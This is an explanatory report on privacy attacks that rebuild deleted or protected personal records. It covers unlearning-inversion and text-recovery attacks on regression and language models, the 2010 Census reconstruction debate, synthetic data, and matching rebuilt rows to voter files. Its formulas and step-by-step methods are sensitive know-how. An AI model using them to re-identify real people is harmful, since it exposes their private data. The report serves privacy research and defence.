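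For linear regression on 442 diabetes patients, the attack was right 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. It was right 99.3 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know the patients' outcomes. For a small neural network on the same patients, it was right 72 per cent of the time. For models that classify breast tumours, it was right 69 per cent of the time against logistic regression, 89 per cent against random forests and every time against a single decision tree. These datasets were small, so each person had an unusually large influence on the model. The attack also worked on larger image-recognition networks with at least 15,000 training pictures, where it identified most of the deleted pictures even when 100 were deleted at once.

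Another attack finds one missing value. Suppose the attacker already knows Mina's fields and wants her outcome. The old model's prediction was closer to the truth than the new one's, because the old model had seen the answer, so the attacker continues in the same direction:

guess = old prediction + λ × (old prediction − new prediction)

In the example of the four patients, the old model predicts 6.8 nights for the deleted patient and the new one predicts 4. With λ = 0.43, the guess is 6.8 + 0.43 × 2.8, or 8.0, which is correct. In larger datasets one person moves the model much less, so λ has to be larger. The best values were 17.5 for house prices and 30 for the diabetes patients, and they cut the average error to about 30 per cent of the better model's. These values were found in hindsight, and a real attacker would have to estimate λ from similar data.

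Gao and colleagues also rebuilt whole records from a nearest-neighbour model, which stores its training records but shows the attacker only its outputs. The attacker sends the model many pictures of handwritten symbols and notes which ones get a different answer after the deletion. Those pictures must have had the deleted picture as their nearest neighbour, so they tend to resemble it. The attacker then reconstructs it by taking a majority vote for each pixel. This worked for 40 of 100 deleted symbols. When the researchers ran those 40 reconstructions through the classifier, it labelled 35 correctly, compared with one for a similar attack that used only the old model.

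The clearest example is a trigram model, an early kind of language model that stores how often each word follows each pair of words. On its own, the model summarizes thousands of sentences, and nobody could tell which phrases belong together. Deleting the nurse's note about Mina lowers the probabilities of "gave up driving", "up driving in" and "driving in June". The attacker finds every three-word phrase whose probability fell and joins them where they overlap to form the only chain that uses them all.

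Gao and colleagues trained such models on about 42,000 sentences and deleted one sentence in each of 1,000 trials. They recovered the complete sentence, in the right order, 97 per cent of the time. With a bigram model, which looks at only one previous word, they recovered it 62 per cent of the time. They still got nearly all the words right, but the two-word phrases could often be joined in more than one order.

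### Neural networks and approximate unlearning

For large neural networks, most researchers study approximate unlearning, which adjusts the old model until it no longer seems to retain the record. The adjustment can itself reveal the record.

*UnlearnShield* (2026) describes the usual attack, called unlearning inversion. The attacker makes up a picture, simulates unlearning it from the old model, and compares the simulated change in the parameters with the real one. The attacker alters the picture until the two changes point in nearly the same direction. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much comparing the two models helps. On chest X-rays, the average cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the deleted image was 0.50 for a basic attack and 0.95 for the best attack that compared the two models. On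 photographs of faces, it rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

Approximate methods often train on some of the remaining records at the same time, to stop the model from getting worse. That mixes other people's data into the change, but doesn't hide the deleted record well enough to prevent reconstruction. *WARP* (2025) filters out the part of the change that fits the remaining data and reports better reconstructions across several models and datasets.

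### Completing a deleted text from its opening

Language models need a different approach, because text is made of separate words that an attacker cannot adjust by small amounts as with a picture. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who knows how a deleted text begins, for example the patient's name, birth date and visit date at the top of a medical note. The attacker has both versions of the model, or has saved the old version's probabilities for each next token.

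At each step, the attack looks for the token whose probability fell most after the deletion, while still preferring tokens that were likely before. For each possible next token it calculates:

log q = log p(new) + w × (log p(old) − log p(new))

Here p(old) and p(new) are the probabilities from the two versions, and w sets how strongly the attack weights the difference. Setting w to 1 gives the old model's prediction.

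Suppose Mina's note reaches the words "known case of". The old model gives "migraine" a probability of 0.30 and "epilepsy" 0.10. The new model still gives "migraine" 0.30 but "epilepsy" only 0.01. Using the old model alone, the attacker would choose "migraine". With w = 2, the score q becomes p(old)² / p(new), which is 0.30 for "migraine" and 1.0 for "epilepsy", so the attacker chooses "epilepsy".

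Under this formula, a nonsense token whose probability fell from one in a million to one in a hundred trillion after the deletion would score 100 and beat both. The attack therefore uses only tokens that had a reasonably high probability under the old model, which in these experiments meant at least 1/100,000 of the probability of the most likely token.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on three collections of text, then fine-tuned again from the same starting point with 10 per cent of the texts deleted. By default they gave the attacker the first half of each deleted text, or the question for question-and-answer pairs. The table shows the percentage of deleted texts for which each method reproduced the rest in full.

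| Model and texts | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, news articles | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Phi-1.5, invented author profiles | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Phi-1.5, biology papers | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, news articles | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, invented author profiles | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, biology papers | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

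The new model provides a baseline for guessing because it was trained on the same kind of text but not on the deleted records. It got almost nothing right, so lucky guesses explain very little of the results in the other columns.

Much of the leak comes from the old model alone, which an attacker could have used without any deletion. For Llama 2 on news articles, comparing the models added only five percentage points. The gain was largest when the old model had partly memorised a text, and it shrank as the researchers trained that model for longer. A model that has fully memorised a note will reproduce it without the comparison. The comparison matters most for notes that the old model has only weakly memorised, which an organisation testing that model might have judged safe.

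The researchers also used another AI model to write 1,000 fake patient records, then deleted 100. The old model alone reproduced 14 of the deleted records, the new model alone reproduced none, and the two together reproduced 21. The researchers had trained for 11 passes over the records, several times more than in the other tests, so a clinic that trains for fewer passes may see lower rates.

Adding unrelated texts during the retraining to hide the deletion lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, even with ten times as many texts added as deleted. Adding random noise to the training updates reduced the success rate to roughly what an attacker could achieve with the old model alone, but with that much noise the new model lost most of what it had learned from the remaining texts.

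### Rebuilding a text without its opening

An attacker who already knows half of a patient's note has a large advantage. *TRACE* (2026) presents an attack on approximate unlearning that starts with no knowledge of the deleted texts. The attack has three steps.

The attacker first finds out which words the deleted texts contained. A language model's embedding layer stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Many unlearning methods run training backwards on the texts to forget, which changes the lists for the tokens in those texts and leaves the others unchanged. The attacker subtracts the embedding layer before the deletion from the one after it and keeps every token whose list has changed. In one test, these were exactly the tokens in the deleted texts. Some models, such as Qwen, share these numbers with the layer that produces the output, so every list changes a little. For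 these models, the attacker keeps the 6,000 tokens whose lists changed most.

The attacker then needs a way to tell whether a string of these tokens is part of a deleted text. This uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that, on average, the model was as unsure about each token as if it were choosing between five equally likely ones. A deleted text should have a low perplexity in the old model and a much higher one in the new model. The score is:

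(new perplexity − old perplexity) / (old perplexity)ᴬ

The top rewards text that the new model has become worse at predicting. The bottom penalises text that never made sense. With A set to 2, some invented candidates for Mina's note would score as follows:

| Candidate | Old perplexity | New perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up driving in June | 5 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The clinic is open today | 4 | 4.4 | 0.025 |
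| June driving in up gave | 400 | 900 | 0.003 |

The exponent A grows with the length of the candidate. The first few words of a real text often look unlikely because the model has little context, so the score penalizes unlikely openings less and becomes stricter as the text gets longer.

In the last step, the attacker searches for the deleted texts. The search starts with tokens that could begin a sentence, such as those with a capital letter, adds every candidate token to each, scores the results and keeps the best. Repeating these steps tends to produce near-copies of one text, so the attacker first keeps a wide range of openings, until they fall into about as many groups as the number of texts the attacker hopes to find. The attacker then completes the openings, dropping any that a finished text already covers.

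The researchers fine-tuned several models on each collection and then used six approximate methods to unlearn randomly chosen texts. The table gives the percentage of deleted texts that the attack recovered in full from Llama 2 7B. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training updates, and negative preference optimisation is a gentler method that treats the deleted texts as examples of bad answers.

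| Texts and unlearning method | 8 deleted | 16 deleted | 32 deleted | 128 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author profiles, gradient ascent | 95% | 93% | 89% | 71% |
| Author profiles, negative preference | 94% | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| News sentences, gradient ascent | 94% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| News sentences, negative preference | 95% | 94% | 87% | 74% |

Deleting more texts at once makes the attack harder, but the attacker can partly compensate by keeping more candidates. For 32 news sentences, doubling the number of openings raised recovery from 87 to 93 per cent.

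To see how much the new model's predictions contribute, the researchers ran the same search but ranked candidates by the old model's perplexity alone. On batches of eight news sentences unlearned by gradient ascent, this recovered 38 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the full attack. On longer biology texts of about 500 tokens, TRACE did better than Wu and colleagues' attack, even though their attack started with the first ten words.

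These percentages measure recall. A deleted text counts as found if any of the attacker's outputs matches it, and the attacker is allowed more outputs than there were deleted texts. Some outputs are wrong but believable. In one deleted news sentence, for example, a woman was not worried about a party's finances. The attack recovered the sentence, but also produced a version that added a date and a claim that the party was in the black. An attacker with only the outputs could not easily tell which was real. The same kind of error in a patient's note could add a false diagnosis.

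### Memorisation and weaker access

How much TRACE recovers depends heavily on how well the old model learned the texts. Experiments tested this with TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on batches of eight news sentences. They also tested an attacker who could see each token's probability in both versions of the model but not the parameters. Without them, the attacker cannot compare the embedding layers and has to search the whole vocabulary.

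| Training passes before deletion | Recovered with parameters | Recovered with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 28% |
| 5 | 76% | 55% |
| 6 | 84% | 58% |

Training for five passes over the data instead of four increased leakage about as much as giving the attacker access to the parameters. Larger models also leaked more than smaller ones, probably because they memorise more. An organisation can therefore reduce the risk before any deletion request by limiting how many times it trains on its records. The output-only results assume that a service reveals token probabilities. A chatbot that returns only finished text would give the attacker much less information.

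Most of the defences that the researchers tried were disappointing:

- **Noise during unlearning.** At the highest level of noise, the share of the deleted text that the attack recovered, averaged over the texts, fell from 88 to 41 per cent. Only about 6 per cent of the tokens that the attacker picked out really came from the deleted texts. But the new model also forgot less.
- **Dropping small updates.** The researchers discarded the smallest 99 per cent of each update. The attack still recovered 82 per cent of the text, and the model had barely unlearned anything.
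- **Further training on the remaining texts.** This brought more tokens into the attacker's list and reduced recovery, but the attack still beat the version that ranked candidates by the old model alone.
- **Compressing the model.** Storing the new model's parameters with less precision, a common way to save memory, left the recovery rate at 95 per cent. Removing half of the parameters reduced it, but also brought back much of what the model had supposedly forgotten.

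Exact retraining protected the deleted texts far better. With four training passes and eight deletions, TRACE recovered 5 per cent of them from a retrained TinyLlama, compared with 51 per cent after approximate unlearning. Most of that 5 per cent may come from the old model, because ranking by the old model alone recovered between 4 and 18 per cent in a similar test with five passes, depending on the unlearning method.

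This seems to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose attack did better against exact retraining than against approximate unlearning. On the author profiles, it completed 12 per cent of the deleted texts after exact retraining and 7 to 9 per cent after the approximate methods. Their attack needs a new model that still writes sensibly, so that its predictions differ from the old model's only where the deleted text matters, and approximate unlearning often damages the model's writing. TRACE, by contrast, benefits from this damage, because a method that pushes the model hard away from particular texts leaves a large and specific mark. A cautious organisation should prefer exact retraining, but it shouldn't assume that retraining prevents an attacker who already knows part of a record from learning more.

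### When the comparison is possible

All of these attacks need the model, or at least its outputs, from both before and after the deletion. This is easy with an open model, because anyone who downloaded the old version still has it and the organisation can't take it back. *TRACE* describes other routes. Companies keep old versions so that they can undo a bad update or pass an audit, which gives engineers and auditors access to both. In federated learning, where hospitals, for example, train a shared model without pooling their records, every participant may receive each new version. Customers who query a model over the internet can compare its outputs before and after the deletion, but only if they recorded the earlier ones.

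An attacker can calculate a linear regression model's parameters from its outputs. The prediction is a weighted sum, so 11 well-chosen queries are enough for an 11-parameter model, provided the service doesn't round its answers much. A clinic that never lets outsiders query its model faces much less risk, mainly from its own staff and anyone who breaks in.

The second condition is that little else changed between the versions. If the clinic deletes two patients before retraining, the regression formula returns a blend of both rows. Suppose the patients are 40 and 70, and the new model's predictions are 3 nights too low for the first and 1 night too low for the second. The attack returns an age of (3 × 40 + 1 × 70) / 4 = 47.5, which is neither patient's age. New patients added in the same update also blur the result. Batching deletion requests therefore gives some protection with a simple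 model, but much less with a language model, where the attacker can separate more than a hundred texts. Batching also doesn't remove the risk to people who stayed in the data, because deletions can expose them too, as Cohen and colleagues show.

The regression attack also needs suitable public data, and the experiments gave the attacker a sample that closely matched the training data. It came from the same survey, year and state, and had the same columns. Someone attacking the clinic in Harlow County would need a sample of similar patients that includes every field in the model. Age and sex would be easy to find, but a table of local patients with diagnoses and blood tests might not exist outside the clinic. The language-model attacks avoid this problem because they don't need a sample of similar people.

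Even a perfect reconstruction returns only the fields the model used, and whether those are enough to find Mina's name depends on what they contain. Text can make her easier to identify, since a nurse's note may mention a sister and a bakery.

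## Recovering records from published tables and cleaned datasets

An organisation that deletes its rows and models can still expose people if it keeps detailed tables of counts. Each count rules out some possible sets of rows, and enough counts may rule out all but one. The attacker needs only the tables, which are often public.

### Four people and three tables

Suppose four people live on block 2044 in Harlow County. A statistics office surveys them, publishes three tables and then deletes their answers.

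| Table | Counts |
|---|---|
| Sex by age group | One man and one woman aged 40 to 44, one man and one woman aged 70 to 74 |
| Sex by race | Two white men, one white woman, one Asian woman |
| Race of people aged 65 or over | Two white people |

Both men are white, and one of the two women is Asian. Both people over 65 are white, so the Asian woman must be the younger one. The attacker now has the sex, age group and race of all four residents, although no table combines the three. A table for a larger area may reveal the Asian woman's exact age. If only one Asian woman in the surrounding neighbourhood is in her early forties, and a neighbourhood table gives her age as 43, then the woman on block 2044 is 43.

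Without the third table, two sets of rows would fit, one in which the younger woman is Asian and one in which the older woman is. The attacker would still know both men's rows and that exactly one Asian woman lives on the block.

Reconstructing a larger block requires a computer. The unknowns are how many residents there are of each possible type, such as white men aged 40 to 44. Each published count gives one equation, and every unknown must be zero or a positive whole number. The attacker gives these constraints to a constraint solver, as Ferry and colleagues did with random forests.

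### Too many accurate answers

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that an organisation reveals nearly all of its data if it answers too many questions about the data too accurately, even if every answer is slightly wrong. In their model, each of n people has a secret value, yes or no. The attacker asks how many people in a chosen group have a yes, and each answer is wrong by at most B.

If an attacker can ask how many people in every possible group have a yes, and each published answer is within B of the true count, then any list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within B is wrong about at most 4B people. One group consists of the people who have a yes but are marked no on the list. The true count for this group is its full size, and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within B of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2B people. By the same argument,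 at most 2B people have a no but are marked yes. With 1,000 patients and answers wrong by up to 5, the attacker would be wrong about at most 20 patients.

Nobody could ask about every possible group of 1,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of questions is enough to reconstruct the data if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people in the dataset. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, argue that this is less alarming than it sounds. For a million people the square root is 1,000, and an error of 1,000 does little harm to a count of several hundred thousand. But in a block of 16 people the square root is 4, and an error of 4 would make a count of one or two useless.

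They also point out that the theorem covers errors added to the answers. If an office alters the rows and then publishes exact counts from them, an attacker can rebuild only the altered rows. The US Census Bureau protected its 2010 tables this way.

### The attack on the 2010 Census

Before computing any tables, the Census Bureau swapped some households with similar households in other places. It then published more than 150 billion statistics from the swapped file, many of them for single census blocks, which can have just one resident. It published individual rows under much stricter rules, releasing only a 10 per cent sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

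Abowd and colleagues, who worked for the Bureau, tested whether the tables revealed the rows that these rules protected. They used 34 of the 180 published table sets to rebuild five variables for each of 308.7 million people: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). Three tables were enough to show that the only resident of one block in Yankton, South Dakota, was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For an Alabama block with 16 residents, the solver proved that only one set of rows fitted the tables.

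The block tables give the number of men and women in each of 38 age groups, which are single years up to 21 and mostly five-year bands after that. The attacker therefore only has to work out each record's race and ethnicity, and the exact age within a band. Those exact ages appear only in tables for census tracts, which are neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people.

To measure how uncertain the reconstruction was, the researchers had the solver look for two sets of rows that both fitted the tables but differed as much as possible. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks it found no difference, so the tables allow only one set of rows. These blocks tended to be small and held 97 million people, or 31 per cent of the population. Nationally, at most 20.1 per cent of the rebuilt rows could differ from the Bureau's file. An outsider could run the same check, since it uses only public tables. Adding two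 tables on race to the solver's input raised the number of people in fully solved blocks from 83 million to 97 million.

These rows exactly match the swapped file when ages are grouped into bands. Of all the rebuilt rows, 91.9 per cent matched people's true answers on all five variables with ages in bands, and 46.6 per cent did with exact ages. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, where the Bureau had swapped more heavily, 74 per cent matched with ages in bands. According to the review *Anonymization*, this is the only documented successful attack of this kind on statistics that an organisation had actually published.

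### Putting names to the rows

The rebuilt rows have no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to two files that do. The first file combined data the Bureau bought from four marketing-data companies between 2009 and 2011. It held 286.7 million usable records, but only 37 per cent agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. The second file took names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent records.

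The attack assigned a race and ethnicity to 166.1 million names using the commercial file, and 41.2 per cent of those assignments were correct. Using the census-quality file, it assigned them to 267.8 million names, and 77.9 per cent were correct.

The commercial name file limited the first result more than the reconstruction did. Even if the Bureau had published everyone's true rows without names, matching them to that file would have been right only 49.4 per cent of the time, so a perfect reconstruction would have added about eight percentage points.

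### The argument about guessing

The Bureau used an earlier version of this attack to justify adding random noise to its 2020 tables. Alabama sued, partly because the noise made the data less accurate. Several researchers argued that the attack did little better than guessing.

The Census Bureau's first headline figure was that 46.5 per cent of rebuilt rows matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) estimates how often such matches would occur by chance. In 10,000 simulated blocks filled with random people, a randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6 per cent of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity is right 77.8 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 per cent, not far below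 the Bureau's figure.

Abowd and colleagues object that this simulation lets several random rows match the same resident. Ten random rows for a 34-year-old woman would count as ten successes even if the block had only one such woman, whereas the Bureau's method lets each person match only once. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the simulation matched age and sex 2.6 per cent of the time, while the Bureau's attack matched all the variables just over 20 per cent of the time.

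Ruggles and Van Riper suggest that the 20 per cent comes from guessing an exact age within a five-year band, which succeeds about one time in five. But the attack could only be right that often if it already had the age band, sex and race right, which is most of the Bureau's point. They accept that anyone can rearrange one of the published tables into nearly perfect rows for each block. They dispute the harm, arguing that age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available from voter registrations.

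*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) went further and made the guesses from the new, noisier tables. Francis guessed each person's race and ethnicity from their address alone, by choosing the most common on their block. These guesses were right 75 per cent of the time for 98 per cent of people. The Bureau's attack was equally accurate, but for 85 per cent of people, and the attacker also had to know their age and sex. Kenny and colleagues, in a 2021 study that Francis cites, predicted race from people's names and the block's population and found that the new noise did not make the predictions worse. Francis concluded that if such guesses are acceptable, as the Bureau says they are, then the Bureau's measure of privacy loss was wrong.

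Abowd and colleagues agree that these guesses are not breaches, and that the attack does about as well as guessing across the whole population. They look instead at people for whom the guess fails. The table shows the share of names each method got right, using the census-quality name file. The weighted guess picks a race and ethnicity at random, in proportion to each group's share of the block's population.

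| Group | Names linked by the attack | Attack | Most common race and ethnicity | Weighted guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 267.8 million | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| People who differ from their block's majority, in fully solved blocks | 5.3 million | 68.5% | 1.7% | 17.2% |
| The same, if nobody else on the block shares their sex and age group | 2.4 million | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The last group contains 3.4 million people. The attack linked 2.4 million of them to a row and correctly found the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million, about two-thirds of the group. It beat the weighted guess by 75 percentage points, which is the fairer comparison because guessing the majority always fails for people outside it. The 75-point gap is strong evidence that the tables reveal these people's own answers. The claim that the attack threatens the population as a whole is much weaker, because the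 attack's advantage disappears once guessing is taken into account.

Someone outside the Bureau would do worse than the last row suggests. With the commercial file, the attack was right 95.4 per cent of the time in the same group, but only among people whom the file had placed on the correct block, and an outsider can't tell who those people are. If the file still lists the previous tenant at Mina's address, and that tenant is a woman of about the same age, the attack assigns Mina's race to the previous tenant. The researchers also used people's true answers to choose the group. An attacker would have to choose people whose rebuilt rows differ from the block's majority, and some of those rows belong to households that the Bureau had swapped in from elsewhere.

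Neither guess uses the person's surname, which the attacker has and which carries some information about race. Adding surnames to the guess would probably narrow the gap, but the attack didn't use them either, so it might also improve with them. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, reports no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using decennial census data to reveal a named person's answers.

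### Many reconstructions that differ only in age

Muralidhar (2022) also objected, in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that many different sets of rows fit the same tables. In one Wyoming tract, 13 Black, non-Hispanic men were aged 25 to 29. The tract table gives their exact ages, but the block tables give only the age band, so there are 308,880 ways to assign the ages to the men.

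Muralidhar built ten random reconstructions of all 338 men in that age band in the tract and matched each to an invented file of names. Matching assigned names to between 76 and 81 per cent of the rows in each reconstruction, but on average, any two reconstructions had the same name on the same row only 16 per cent of the time.

The ten reconstructions differ only in exact ages. For any given block, all ten contain the same number of Black men in their late twenties. The Bureau's attack looks for a match on exact age first and then on age band. A man who is the only one in his age band on his block is therefore always matched to the same row and assigned the same race, so Muralidhar's objection does not apply to him.

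The lack of exact ages does matter for people whose neighbours share their sex and age band but not their race. Another block in the same tract had 13 men aged 25 to 29, of whom nine were white and non-Hispanic, three were white and Hispanic, and one was Asian. The tables show that one of the 13 is Asian, but an attacker with all 13 names cannot tell which one without exact ages. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer distinguish reconstructing a record in this way from re-identifying the person it describes. Only about 44 per cent of people in the 2010 Census were the only person of their sex and age on their block.

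### Swapping and the 2020 system

Abowd and colleagues then ran the same attack on the 2010 data with other protections in place. The table shows the results for the 3.4 million most exposed people, again using the census-quality name file.

| Protection | People linked | Race and ethnicity right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97% |
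| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 78% |
| The 2020 system | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 22% |

Swapping moves some households but leaves the counts for everyone else exact. Even when half of all households were moved, the attack was right about three times in four. The 2020 system adds random noise to the counts, under a formal guarantee called differential privacy. The noise changes the reported number of people of each sex and age group on a block, so most names no longer match any row, and the remaining matches are right about as often as the weighted guess.

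The other options would have made the data less useful. Swapping half of all homes made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. The Bureau's 1980 method of leaving small counts blank would have removed up to 88 per cent of the block-level tables that states use to redraw voting districts.

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer think the comparison with swapping is unfair. In 2010 the Bureau kept every block's total and voting-age populations exact, but with the new system it kept only state totals exact. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving up exact block totals, not from the new kind of noise, so they want the Bureau to test both methods with the same totals fixed. They also argue that the Bureau added so little noise that the formal guarantee means very little. If they are right, the attack results in the table are better evidence for the 2020 system than the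 guarantee is, but those results cover only the attacks the Bureau tried.

### Ranking the rebuilt rows

When several sets of rows fit the published tables, an attacker can still find out which rows are more likely to be correct. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) start with a random set of rows and adjust it step by step until its counts are close to the published ones. They do this 100 times from different starting points and rank the rows by how often they appear in the results.

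Without the third table, both men on block 2044 would appear in every successful reconstruction, while the younger woman would be Asian in some and white in others. The men's rows would therefore rank first. The program does not sample evenly from all possible reconstructions, so the ranking is only a rule of thumb, but it works well.

The researchers tested the method on one census tract from each state. The true answers are secret, so they used an artificial version of the 2010 data the Bureau had released. When they rebuilt every field except the block, more than 90 per cent of the top-ranked rows were correct, down to a rank equal to half the number of distinct rows in the tract.

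They compared the attack with guesses based on people from the whole country, the same state, the same county and the same tract. The attack easily beat all but the tract guess. For that guess, they split the tract's residents in half, attacked one half and used the other as the guess, which is far more data than a real attacker would have. When the attack started from that second half instead of from random rows, it beat the tract guess too.

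The method did even better on survey data with 16 to 21 fields per person, such as income, disability and citizenship. The attacker had only counts for every combination of two or three fields, yet the attack, starting from random values, beat the strongest guess. More fields make a correct guess less likely, so the published counts help the attacker more. A clinic's records would resemble this survey more than the census, which has only a few fields per person.

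The ranking shows which rows are more likely to be real, but not how likely they are. A row also counts as correct if anyone in the data has those values, so a high score does not mean that the row identifies a single person.

### Proving single claims

The census attack used tables about people, but the Bureau also publishes household tables, which cover more sensitive matters. Abowd and colleagues suggest that similar attacks on these could show whether someone was in a same-sex marriage, had an adopted child or had more people living in the home than the lease allowed.

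Household tables are harder to reverse because each household has more fields and the counts cover fewer of their combinations. In *Generate-then-Verify*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild ten fields for every household on 50 blocks, one from each state, using 621 counts per block. The fields included home ownership, household size, family type and the age of the householder (the person in whose name the home is owned or rented). Only one of the 50 blocks had a single set of rows that fit its counts.

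They then looked for smaller facts that must be true in every set of rows that fits the tables. The solver first produces up to 100 such sets, and the attacker keeps only the claims that hold in all of them. For block 2044 without the third table, the attacker would keep "exactly one Asian woman lives here" but not "the Asian woman is aged 40 to 44". The attacker then uses the solver to search for a set that fits the tables but makes a remaining claim false. If no such set exists, the claim is certain.

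The 50 blocks had 486 households. The researchers discarded any claim that an attacker could read straight from one table. They then counted the households that a claim certain to be true singled out from all others on the block. Claims about five fields singled out 166 households, or 34 per cent. Claims about eight fields singled out 61, and claims about all ten singled out two.

Few of these claims could have been lucky guesses. The researchers calculated how often each claim would be true of a block of the same size filled with random households from the same tract, and the median was below 5 per cent. As in the ranking study, the test data was an artificial file, so the claims are certain to hold for that file but not for real families.

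Even when a claim about a household is certain, it doesn't include a name. But the blocks in this test had about ten households each, so a neighbour or landlord might be able to identify a family from the claim that the only renters on a block are a couple with a young child. A remote attacker would need a list of addresses that also showed who rents and who has children.

### Cleaned copies

Some organisations keep individual rows but remove names, drop columns or round values. Someone with a fuller version of the same data can often undo this. The best-known example is UCI Adult, a dataset of about 49,000 people from a 1994 US census survey. Researchers have used it for decades to test programs that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

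In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues rebuilt a larger version of the UCI Adult dataset from the public files of the original survey. UCI Adult records only whether a person's income is above $50,000, while the rebuilt version gives the income itself. The researchers were trying to improve the dataset, not to attack it, and they identified nobody because the survey files contain no names.

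Erasing one person's row from UCI Adult would leave a more detailed row about the same person in the survey files. The clinic in Harlow County is better protected if nobody else holds its records. If an insurer or a regional health register has records on the same patients, anyone with access to those files could match them to the clinic's cleaned copy and fill in what the clinic removed.

### Synthetic data

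The safety of synthetic data, in which each row describes an invented person, depends on which facts about the real data the generating program preserves and how precisely. A synthetic copy of block 2044 that matched all three tables exactly would have to contain the four real rows, since no other rows fit. Dick and colleagues make the same point about larger datasets. If synthetic rows reproduce a set of statistics exactly, an attacker can recover the statistics by counting the rows and then run the usual attack.

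The 2020 census system adds noise to its statistics, uses them to produce a file of artificial people, and computes the published tables from that file. Abowd and colleagues matched this file directly to names, without reconstructing records from the tables. For the most exposed people, the file gave the right race and ethnicity 21.8 per cent of the time, the same as rows rebuilt from the tables and only slightly better than the weighted guess. The Bureau could therefore publish the artificial rows without adding to the risk from the tables.

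Many synthetic data generators learn from the real rows without adding noise or matching a fixed list of statistics. The diffusion model that Golob and colleagues tested exposed some people whose rows it had not copied, so checking a synthetic file only for copied rows would miss these people.

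## Matching a nameless record to a voter file

Suppose an attacker has rebuilt Mina Calloway's birth date, sex, ZIP code and diagnosis but doesn't know whose they are. In the United States, the attacker would usually look for the name in a voter file, a state's list of registered voters. These files cover about seven adults in ten, and in most states outsiders can get a copy.

### What a voter file contains

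Every state except North Dakota requires people to register before they vote. The form asks for a name, address, birth date and identifying number, and many states also ask for sex, race, party or phone number, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024). The state then releases a shorter public version, which may list the elections in which a person voted but never whom they voted for. Protect Democracy's *How Federal Efforts to Access Voter Data Affect Our Privacy* (2025) notes that no state releases full Social Security or driver's licence numbers.

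The public versions differ most in the fields that a linkage attack needs. The table shows what six states released under the rules the Commission listed in January 2023.

| State | Who can see or request the file | Birth details | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | The public | Full date | Yes | Yes |
| Maryland | Registered Maryland voters | Full date | Yes | No |
| North Carolina | Anyone | Age | Yes | Yes |
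| Alabama | Parties, and others if the county agrees | Year | Yes | Yes |
| Minnesota | Registered Minnesota voters | Year | No | No |
| Alaska | Anyone | None | No | No |

If Harlow County were in South Carolina, an attacker could look up Mina's birth date, sex and ZIP code in the voter file. In Alaska, the attacker could match only on her ZIP code.

Prices vary just as widely. According to Ballotpedia, eight states gave the file to qualified requesters for free as of July 2026, while thirty states and Washington, D.C., charged at most $1,000. Alabama charges a cent per record, or about $37,000 for the full file. Twelve states restrict both who may get the file and how they may use it, and many ban commercial use. These rules make misuse illegal but can't prevent it, and data brokers also sell voter data.

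The public version omits some people and lists others without an address. Most states, for example, let victims of domestic abuse hide their details. The state's own copy contains much more information. Protect Democracy reports that the US Justice Department had demanded voter files from at least 40 states by December 2025, in most cases asking for far more than the public version includes. Someone with access to a state's own copy could match on full birth dates even where the public file gives only the year.

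### Exact matching

The simplest method is to look for voters whose birth date, sex and ZIP code are identical to those in the rebuilt row. If exactly one voter fits, the attacker claims a match.

Ansolabehere and Hersh (2017), in *ADGN*, describe how to match records across very large files. They worked for the Justice Department in lawsuits over a Texas law requiring voters to show photo identification, estimating how many of the state's 13.5 million registered voters had none. To do this, they matched the voter file to a list of 25 million state IDs and to several federal lists.

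They first put the files into the same format. They removed apostrophes, hyphens and endings such as "Jr" from names, wrote all dates the same way and reduced each address to a house number and ZIP code. Where a voter's sex was missing, they inferred it from the first name, and an attacker could often fill in a missing sex column the same way.

They then matched on several combinations of address, birth date, sex and name, and accepted a match on any of them. A woman who changed her surname when she married would not match on name but would still match on address, birth date and sex. When they required name, address and birth date all to agree, they failed to match 1.9 million voters, about three times as many as with the combinations. For records that also had Social Security numbers, the combinations found 97.5 per cent of the matches found using those numbers.

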